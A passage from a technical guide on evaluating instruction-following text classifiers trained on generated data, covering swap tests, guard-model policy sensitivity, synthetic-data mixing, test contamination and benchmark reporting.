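| *Self-Instruct* | 29.6% | 28.9% | 36.8% |

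One possible reason is that each instance in the converted tasks has its own answer options. These often show what kind of answer is needed, so the model can rely less on the instruction. *MUFFIN* also differs from the other datasets in its generators and texts, so these scores can't isolate the effect of using several tasks per text. A more direct test of whether the model reads the instruction is to change the instruction and see how the model's answers change.

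### Keeping the text and changing the rule

In a swap test, the text stays the same and the instruction changes so that the correct answer changes too. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a project on moderating images, pairs two policies that require opposite decisions about the same image and gives credit only if the model gets both right. This is a good way to score the test because a model that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice, so it gets 50% accuracy but a pair score of zero.

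The test also needs a control, such as a rewording, that changes the instruction but not the correct answer. Otherwise a model that changes its answers at random could appear to follow the rule.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a swap test on three sets of political texts. They kept the label names but moved each definition to a different label, so that "rally" might have the definition of "march". They tried ten such rearrangements on 1,000 texts per dataset, before and after fine-tuning on the original human labels. The results for Mistral 7B were:

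| Dataset | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Change after fine-tuning (new definition / original label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in US news | 10.8% | 55.8% | −3.9 / +10.8 points |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | −0.2 / +29.4 points |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | −0.1 / +7.8 points |

Fine-tuning improved F1 on the ordinary task in every case, but it also made the model more likely to keep the old labels when the definitions changed. An ordinary test would have shown only the improvement. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, except on manifestos, where fine-tuning produced a 2-point gain in following the new definitions.

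These are old, small models, and each was trained on a single task with fixed definitions. A model can learn such a task without using the definitions, so the experiment doesn't show what training on many instructions would do. The test is also harsh, since a person might well hesitate if told that "rally" now means a march. It measures whether a model can follow a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it can apply a slightly different boundary.

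Examples in the prompt had a stronger effect than definitions alone. With some definitions swapped, Mistral scored 0.370 on the texts about Pakistan when the examples still had their old labels, and 0.739 when the examples matched the new definitions. In older studies that Mishra and colleagues review, randomising the labels of examples sometimes made little difference, but models could also learn new label mappings from examples.

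Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, avoided the problem of contradictory names in part of their study. They tested small models that return a probability for each option without writing text. Each option has a name and a definition. On three ordinary classification tasks, two of the models scored as follows:

| What the options contained | LAYA | VON |
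|---|---|---|
| Names and definitions | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Names only | 85.6% | 51.0% |
| Definitions only, with the options called A and B, and so on | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| Definitions with the names of the wrong classes | 13.6% | 85.1% |

LAYA could use the definitions of the options but mostly didn't when the options had meaningful names. This did no harm on ordinary tasks. The researchers then wrote support-ticket tasks in which only the definition contained the rule, such as escalating refund requests from customers on a certain plan. LAYA scored 74.2% when the options were called "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were called A and B. The meaningful names didn't contradict the rule, so even a sensible name can make a model less likely to follow it. Two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, improved by 12 and 15 points with neutral names.

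An earlier study by Sun and colleagues found that renaming options changed the answers of a similar commercial model, and attributed this to the part of the model that scores the options. Azizi and colleagues dispute that explanation. LAYA's code writes each name in front of its definition, while VON's code passes on only the definition. LAYA's answers stopped depending on the names when they were removed from its input. Adding the names to VON's input reduced its accuracy with the wrong names from 85.1% to 22.8%. Because Azizi and colleagues changed nothing else in either model, these results are strong evidence that the prompt format was responsible.

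Removing the names raised LAYA's score on the ticket tasks to 89.1% but lowered it on the ordinary ones from 84.9% to 80.7%, because real names carry useful information. A reasonable compromise for training data is to use meaningful names in most instances and neutral ones in the rest, as Hum did when it replaced some names with "Label1".

VON had a different weakness. When the researchers negated a yes-or-no question, which reversed every correct answer, all the typed models they tested kept giving roughly the same answers. So a model that ignores the names may still not read the question.

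In practice, a guard model may miss a change to its policy. *LPG* (2026) took conversations that broke a policy and removed only the rule they had broken, which made "safe" the correct answer. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which had been trained specifically on policies, did so in only 36%. Yet with the full policy in place, DynaGuard had the highest F1 of the three setups, at 56.6%, and Qwen3-4B without reasoning had the lowest, at 26.9%. Qwen3-4B's 64% may overstate how closely it follows the policy, since a model inclined to answer "safe" has an advantage in this test.

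DynaGuard's training data may be part of the cause. Half of it came from ordinary safety datasets, where a model can recognise most violations by their harmful content without checking the exact rule.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) ran the same test on the guard model that *LPG* had introduced. The model had flagged 182 conversations as unsafe. Removing the rule that the conversation broke changed the verdict in only 44.5% of them, even though the model named the right rule 91% to 95% of the time when it was present. The controls suggest that the model's verdicts were otherwise stable. Reordering the rules left 92.5% of verdicts unchanged, and adding irrelevant rules wrongly changed only 2.7% to "safe". A guard model that names the correct rule may therefore still base its verdict on something else.

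A developer can run a basic version of this test on a few hundred unlabelled texts by writing two instructions that should always give opposite answers. For the gaming forum, the first could be to answer yes if a post mentions cheating software, and the second to answer yes if it doesn't. To test a finer change in the rule, someone has to label the texts under both versions.

### More instructions or more examples

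With a fixed budget, a developer can generate many examples of a few tasks or a few examples of many tasks. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, studied this choice with a task that involves no ordinary language, in which each instruction is a rule for replacing letters. The rule "an → ox", for example, turns "banana" into "boxana", because it applies only to the first match.

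In one experiment, small GPT-2 models were trained from scratch on one million examples and tested only on new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples per rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, including when each rule had only a handful of examples. The change happened abruptly at about 400 rules.

In another version, some rules didn't match the string, and the correct answer in those cases was to copy it unchanged. Models trained on too few rules copied every string, much as a classifier might ignore its instruction and always give the most common answer.

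The number of rules wasn't the only thing that mattered:

- **Kinds of rule.** Models that trained only on rules with one pattern, such as repeated letters, failed on less restricted rules. Training on three patterns together worked with 5,000 rules but not with 500.
- **Kinds of text.** With 1,000 rules, accuracy was 41% if the letters to be replaced appeared once in every training string, and 94% if the number of appearances varied.
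- **Balance.** With 1,000 rules, performance fell sharply when a few rules had most of the examples. With 10,000 or more, it hardly changed.

For classification, these results support spending money on different tasks before adding more texts for each one. Fifty rewordings of one sentiment task probably resemble the rules with a single pattern. The texts within each task should also vary.

The thresholds themselves don't apply to classification. Code produced every answer in these experiments, so there were no wrong labels, and a letter rule has no borderline cases. Two examples of a classification task may not show a model where the boundary between labels lies. The models also began with no knowledge of language. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that its setting may leave out the effects of language and pretraining.

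Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 40,000 examples of a harder task, in which the model had to replace a word and encrypt the replacement. Again, the model only learned to do more than copy the text when it was trained on enough different instructions. They also found that adding instructions on other subjects improved the code a model wrote. Neither experiment involved classification.

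### Adding real data

Generated data can seem more useful than it is if adding it also makes training longer. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, a classifier's F1 rose from 0.120 with 165 real patents to 0.702 with generated ones added. When the researchers instead repeated the 165 patents at random until the training set was as large as one with generated data, F1 was 0.678.

The original baseline was low partly because training was short. With 16 patents per update and at most ten passes through the data, the classifier received no more than 110 updates, while a single pass through more than 20,000 generated texts takes over 1,200 updates. The remaining gain of 0.024 is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.018.

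More training explains much less of the gain for the second classifier, ModernBERT, than for the first. Repetition raised ModernBERT's score only from 0.314 to 0.354, while generated data raised it to 0.622. These scores are less reliable, though, because a numerical fault affected some of ModernBERT's other results.

The researchers also kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of real patents, repeating them as needed:

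| Share of real patents | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.678 | 0.354 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.704 | 0.519 |
| None | 0.290 | 0.183 |

A mixture with 20% to 30% real data did best for both classifiers. For BERT-for-Patents, the exact share of real data may matter less than having some. The set that scored 0.702 contained all 165 real patents once each, which was less than 1% of the total. Shuffling the real and generated texts together also worked better than training on one kind and then the other.

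Generated data became less useful as the number of real patents grew. With 781 real patents, the best generated data brought BERT-for-Patents to a score of 0.763, while simple edits such as swapping in synonyms brought it to 0.750. With all 9,566 real patents, generated data raised the score only from 0.876 to 0.883.

These classifiers had one fixed task and no instructions. Repeating real rows can help a model learn a task it already has, but the letter-rule experiments suggest repetition won't help with new ones. For instruction tuning, a developer should still run the repetition control and score known and new tasks separately.

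Mixing generated and human-made data doesn't always help. In tests by Lou and colleagues, T5-3B averaged 40.0 on four benchmarks when fine-tuned on human-made data from Super-NaturalInstructions alone, 37.1 on *MUFFIN* alone and 35.3 on a mixture that was 70% *MUFFIN*. They suspect that the two datasets' different ways of organising tasks interfere with each other. But adding *Dynosaur* data to the same human-made collection had brought a small gain.

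An average can also hide losses. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* that generated maths problems improved some of Llama 3's stronger skills but worsened some of its weaker ones. In classification, performance on a rare label could similarly fall as the overall score rises, so it makes sense to compare mixtures label by label.

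The best-known result for generated classification tasks comes from Wang and colleagues' embedding model, whose classification average on MTEB was almost the same with and without human-labelled data. Their other training runs help explain why:

| Training data | Classification | Search |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, a human-labelled search dataset | 71.6 | 54.4 |
| Generated data only | 78.2 | 46.9 |
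| Generated data and MS MARCO | 78.3 | 52.2 |
| Generated data and 13 public datasets | 78.5 | 56.9 |

Adding generated data to MS MARCO raised the classification average by 6.7 points, which is good evidence that the generated data helped. The gain from 78.2 to 78.5 with the 13 public datasets is less informative, because those datasets are mainly for search and question answering. They improved search by 10 points but contained little that could help with classification, so the comparison doesn't show that generated data can replace human-labelled classification data.

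MTEB trains a small classifier on labelled examples, which also makes the task easier than it would be for a new user. The classifier learns what the labels mean from those examples, so the embedding model never has to match a text to a label's name. Every text in a dataset has the same instruction, so a model could score 78 without being able to follow a changed rule.

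## Testing the model on tasks it has not seen

A classifier that reads instructions has to work on instructions written after it was trained. Developers often call any test of this "zero-shot", whether the test uses a new message from a tenant or a new kind of decision. A model can handle new messages and still fail at new kinds of decisions.

### Five kinds of novelty

Suppose the training data includes an instruction to decide how soon the housing association needs to act on a tenant's message, with the labels "emergency", "repair" and "other". A test can depart from it in five ways:

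| What is new | Example | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | A message about a broken lift, with the same instruction | The model has learned this task. |
| Wording | "How urgent is this message?", with the same labels and definitions | The model doesn't depend on one phrasing. |
| Label space | The same question, with the labels "today", "this week" and "no deadline" | The model can draw new boundaries. |
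| Task | Decide which department should reply | The model can make a decision it never practised. |
| Domain | Decide how soon a vet should see the animal in an owner's message | The skill carries over to another kind of text. |

The rows aren't in strict order of difficulty. Judging urgency at a vet's practice may be easier for the model than applying a new set of labels to the tenants' messages.

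Most software splits a dataset by row, which tests the model on new texts but not on new tasks. If a dataset has 100 tasks with 50 texts each, and a random tenth of its 5,000 rows goes into the test set, each task will have an average of five rows in the test set and 45 in the training set. Having fewer examples per task barely helps. With three per task, the average in Microsoft's embedding data, a test row has a new task only if the task's other two rows also land in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

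Splitting by instruction is better, but an instruction and its rewording can still end up on opposite sides of the split. In a dataset like *Unnatural Instructions*, which reuses inputs and outputs for its rewordings, the test set could even contain a text and answer from the training set. The developer should group all the instructions that ask for the same decision, then assign each whole group to either training or testing.

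Texts that appear under several instructions need the same treatment. If 100 tasks share 1,000 texts, and the developer holds out ten tasks and 100 texts, only 1% of the rows combine a held-out task with a held-out text. Another 81% contain neither and can be used for training. The remaining 18% contain one but not the other, and the developer has to leave them out of both the training and test sets.

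### How test tasks get into training

Even a careful split covers only the developer's own dataset. Public test tasks can still reach the model by two routes.

Test tasks can enter the training data through the language model that generates it. Asked to brainstorm useful classification tasks, a language model will probably suggest the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news stories and the intents of bank customers. Aarab's benchmark has a dataset for each of these. Training on generated examples of a task means the task is no longer new, even if the generator copied none of the test texts. Training on film reviews is fine if users will want to classify them, but the score on film reviews then measures performance on a familiar task.

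The test set may also have been in the base model's pretraining data. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) cites work by Li and Flanigan, who compared tasks released before and after models were trained and concluded that contamination was widespread.

Evertz and colleagues measured how much leaked test data can inflate a score by adding test items to the training data of a small model fine-tuned to find security flaws in code. With a fifth of the test set included, F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on three datasets, and it kept rising almost in proportion as they added more. The added items were exact copies with their labels, so generated examples that reproduce only the idea of a task would probably raise the score less.

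Each of the usual checks has a blind spot:

| Check | What to do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the category | Remove every training task of the same type as a test task. | The same decision under another name, and anything the base model learned earlier |
| Compare texts | Search for long runs of words that training and test texts share. | Paraphrases, translations and new texts for the same task |
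| Ask for a continuation | Give the model half of a test item and see whether it can complete it. | Anything the model remembers but can't recite |
| Use recent texts | Test on texts written after the training cut-offs of both the generator and the base model. | Old tasks with new texts |
| Use private data | Test on labels that nobody has published. | Texts or task descriptions that are public elsewhere |

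Excluding a category of tasks from training gives the clearest evidence of how a model handles new tasks, and Wei and colleagues tested FLAN this way. It also removes useful training data, so a developer can train one model without the category for testing and another on all the data for release. The first model's results then estimate how the released model will do on tasks that are new to it.

Evertz and colleagues tried the continuation check on seven models, using a public collection of flaws in well-known software. They gave each model half of a programmer's note or half of a function, and no model completed any of the 100 notes or 100 functions, even approximately. They concluded that contamination was unlikely. However, a model could have learned that a function is faulty without being able to reproduce its code. A clean result is also more convincing if the same check detects contamination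 in a model known to have trained on the test set, since otherwise the check could be too weak to find it.

If a test set has texts from before and after the model's training cut-off, the developer can compare the scores on the two groups. A much lower score on the newer texts suggests contamination, although those texts may simply be harder.

Private data is the best protection against testing a model on tasks it has already seen. Pangakis and Wolken collected 27 yes-or-no tasks from 11 datasets in password-protected archives and had GPT-4 label 1,000 texts for each. The median accuracy was 0.85 and the median F1 was 0.71, but F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. Two tasks that used the same political speeches had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81. On nine tasks, GPT-4 either missed more than half of the positive cases or was wrong about more than half of those it marked positive.

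GPT-4 is an old model, so its exact scores are mainly of historical interest. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found better results partly because GPT-4 had memorised those studies' public datasets, but they can't be certain. The researchers' own tasks also came from specialised social science, and some required cultural knowledge. The passwords didn't hide everything, because the articles describing the tasks are published.

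### Generated tests can be too easy

A developer with no human labels may be tempted to generate the test set as well. *BARRED* is a good check on this idea because its developers tested every system on both human-labelled and generated data. GPT-5-mini wrote the generated tests in much the same way as the training data, but from different starting examples, and a person verified every item. The table gives accuracy on the human-labelled test, then on the generated one:

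| Task | GPT-4.1-nano, untuned | GPT-4.1-nano, tuned | GPT-5-mini, the generator | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Employees' locations | 0.70 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.82 / 0.97 |
| Research plans | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.58 |
| Health advice | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.99 | 0.73 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.97 |

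On health advice, the tuned model made about 22 mistakes on 200 human-labelled items but only about one on 123 generated items. A developer who saw only the result on generated items would think the task was solved. GPT-5-mini's 21-point gap is also far too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about seven points.

The two tests rank the systems differently. GPT-5-mini scores higher than the untuned GPT-4.1-nano on the generated health test but lower on the human-labelled one, although the second difference is small enough to be due to chance.

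Several things could explain the gap. GPT-5-mini wrote the generated health test, so the items may match how it classifies health advice, and its score did rise more than any other system's. But this can't be the only reason, because all ten systems tested, including models from other developers, scored higher on the generated test. The generated items are probably clearer, and the person who checked them may have accepted some proposed labels too readily.

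The human-labelled health test came from an existing dataset. Its labellers may have followed conventions that the written policy doesn't mention, and some of their labels may be wrong. If so, the tuned model's score of 0.89 partly reflects how well it matches those conventions and mistakes, and its accuracy under the policy could be higher.

The gap was much smaller for the rule about customers who repeat a message. The three tuned models, GPT-5-mini and one guard model scored two to four points lower on the generated test than on the human-labelled one. With only 158 human-labelled and 114 generated items, those reversals could be due to chance. Applying this rule means counting repetitions, which leaves less room for interpretation than "health advice" does.

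The results on the research plans are more worrying. GPT-4.1, which hadn't trained on generated data, fell from 0.80 on the human-labelled plans to 0.58 on the generated ones, while GPT-4.1-nano, which had been tuned on such data, rose from 0.93 to 0.98. Tuning may have taught the small model to recognise the faults that GPT-5-mini tends to write into plans, as well as the rule itself. The human-labelled score is better evidence here because a person invented the faults in those plans, after the researchers had repaired the missing tags.

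In these tests, "human" refers more to the labels than to the texts. For the two customer-service rules, only 34 and 22 items came from DynaBench, and the researchers added the rest. Each tuned model was also tested on the same rule it was trained on, so none of these scores measures performance on a new task. Measuring that requires new rules as well as new texts, so Hoover and colleagues kept separate rules for DynaBench's test set.

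A generated test is useful for finding bugs and covering rare cases, but its score shouldn't be used as a measure of accuracy on real messages.

### A benchmark with no labelled examples

The broadest recent comparison is Aarab's BTZSC benchmark from March 2026. It tests 38 models on public English datasets: six for sentiment, three for intent, two for emotion and eleven labelled as topic. Every model gets the same texts and the same short phrase for each label, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive".

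The model families use those phrases differently. An embedding model picks the label closest to the text. A reranker treats the text as a search query and the labels as documents. Older classifiers trained on natural language inference judge whether the label follows from the text, and instruction-tuned language models choose a letter from a list. Aarab uses no labelled examples, even to choose settings, and gives each dataset equal weight in the average.

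These are the macro F1 scores of the best model in each family, with Microsoft's embedding model added:

| Model | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| GTE-large, embedding | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, inference | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
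| E5-Mistral-7B, embedding | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Instruction-tuned models rank second, but that ranking depends on the mix of datasets. Half of the datasets are categorized as topic classification, where these models do best. If the four dataset types had equal weight, Mistral Nemo and the much smaller GTE-large would tie at about 0.59.

The topic heading is also misleading, because six of its eleven datasets are about toxic or offensive language. Mistral Nemo averages 0.85 on those six, compared with 0.76 for the reranker. On the four that sort texts by subject, the reranker does better, with 0.60 to Mistral Nemo's 0.53. The result is therefore more encouraging for content moderation than for sorting messages by subject.

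E5-Mistral is an embedding model that Wang and colleagues at Microsoft trained partly on generated tasks. It averaged 78.5 for classification on MTEB, where a small classifier first learns from labelled examples. On a second benchmark, which provides no labelled examples, it does well on intent and has one of the best scores on emotion, but it averages only 0.29 on the six toxicity datasets. Its accuracy on one of these, a dataset about sexist posts, is 8% because it assigns almost every post to the rare class. One likely reason is that labels such as "toxic" and "non-toxic" share most of their wording and have similar embeddings. The two benchmarks use different datasets and measures, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a model can clearly score well on MTEB and still classify poorly when it has only the labels to go on.

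Aarab repeated the comparison on eight English datasets from MTEB, also without labelled examples. Models ranked similarly on the two benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order. But three of the eight datasets are in both benchmarks, so some of the agreement comes from that overlap. The reranker came first again, with 0.71. The best embedding models reached 0.67 and the best instruction-tuned model 0.62, reversing the order of those two families in the first comparison.

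Newer models score well above some of these scores. On Banking77, a dataset of 77 banking intents, the best score in BTZSC was 0.71, from an embedding model, and Qwen3-4B scored 0.37. In October 2026, *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.67 on Banking77 for the newer Qwen3.5-4B and 0.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model.

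Part of the small model's improvement may come from the prompt. Aarab's method needs a different single character for each of the 77 options, which is an awkward way to answer. Banking77 has also been public since 2020, so any of these models may have been trained on it.

### A minimum test plan

For the housing association, a reasonable minimum would be eight tasks that are missing from the training data, with 200 real messages for each. People would label all 1,600 without seeing any model's answer. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error for one task is about 5.5 points, which is small enough to detect a serious failure but too large to distinguish two similar models.

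Evaluators should test each task with several wordings of its instruction, which takes more computing but no more labels. Suppose a model scores 0.78, 0.76, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.61 on five versions of one instruction. The mean is 0.72, but a user whose wording resembles the last version gets a much worse classifier. The results should include the mean, lowest and highest scores. Evaluators should also check that all the versions describe the same decision, since a change of meaning would look like sensitivity to wording.

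Published results often don't report how much a score depends on the wording of the prompt. Aarab's benchmark uses one phrase per label to keep the comparison fair, so it can't measure how much a score depends on the phrase. Evertz and colleagues found that 23 of 72 security papers probably had a problem of this kind, such as using one fixed prompt for every model. Adding detail can also change a score. Wu and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on Banking77 from 0.67 to 0.72 by adding a definition to each label.

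A developer who tries several prompts and reports only the best one is fitting the prompt to the test data. Pangakis and Wolken avoided this by revising their prompts on 250 texts and then testing on 1,000 others. Their revisions usually brought only small gains, so a better prompt is unlikely to help much if the model can't do the task.

Texts whose label changes when the prompt is reworded are worth keeping. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each text at least five times with the same prompt. It gave the same answer every time for about 85% of the texts, and those labels were noticeably more accurate than the rest. Comparing answers across different wordings could also show which messages a person should read.

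Accuracy needs macro F1 beside it. If a share *p* of the texts belongs to one of two classes, a model that always chooses that class has accuracy *p* and a macro F1 of:

macro F1 = *p* / (1 + *p*)

With *p* = 0.92, accuracy is 92% and macro F1 is 0.48. BERT-large, a 2018 model with no training for zero-shot classification, came close to this on the dataset of sexist posts in Aarab's benchmark, with 91% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.48. The winning reranker had a macro F1 of 0.64 but only 82% accuracy, so ranking by accuracy alone would put BERT-large ahead of it, even though BERT-large is useless for this task.

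Vajjala and Shimangaud reported only accuracy because their methods always ranked in the same order by macro F1. That was reasonable for their comparison, but a developer can't know whether the two rankings will match without calculating both metrics.

A test of the tuned model needs two baselines, the untuned model and the generator. Scores from the untuned model show what it could already do, and scores from the generator show whether the smaller model performs worse than the generator. In *BARRED*, tuning raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on repeated messages from 0.52 to 0.96, but GPT-5-mini, the generator, scored 0.94. The tuned model was clearly better than GPT-5-mini on only one of the four human-labelled tests, health advice. On the other three it was within two points, so it roughly matched its generator, which may still be worth having. On Banking77, Wu and colleagues paid $4.11 per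 1,000 texts to classify with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.85. Their method for Qwen3.5-4B cost about $0.06 per 1,000, after a one-off $3.40 for label definitions and rules, but scored 0.77.

The developer should run every baseline on the same texts and wordings and record its exact version, because a tuned classifier could beat one model and lose to another from the same family. When Evertz and colleagues repeated a test of hate speech detection with three models from the GPT-4 family, accuracy ranged from 77% to 89%, and the share of hateful posts they detected ranged from 41% to 82%.

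If some human labels exist for a task, a small classifier trained on them is a useful third baseline. With 1,000 labelled examples, such classifiers beat GPT-4 on 10 of the 14 tasks for which Pangakis and Wolken had enough data. With 250 examples, GPT-4 did better on 18 of 27 tasks. The repeated-data control and the swap test described earlier belong in the plan too, since a high score on new tasks doesn't show where the gain came from or whether the model would respond to a changed rule.

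Finally, the results should list every task separately. Here is an invented test in which each task has four equally common labels, so guessing would score 25%:

| Task | Texts | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood of the message | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Type of repair | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| Which department should reply | 25 | 6 | 24% |
| Who is responsible for the cost | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| What the tenant wants to happen | 25 | 9 | 36% |
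| All texts together | 1,000 | 885 | 88.5% |

The model scores 88.5% overall but is close to guessing on four of the five tasks. Giving each task equal weight lowers the average to 43%, which exposes the problem. But even that average would be high if most of the tasks were versions of the easy one. An average can also be far from the individual scores. In Aarab's benchmark, Mistral Nemo scored 0.95 on film reviews and 0.35 on banking intents, which average 0.65. The four weak scores are also very uncertain, with margins of 17 to 19 points, because they rest on only 25 texts each. The developer should label more of those messages before trying to repair the model.
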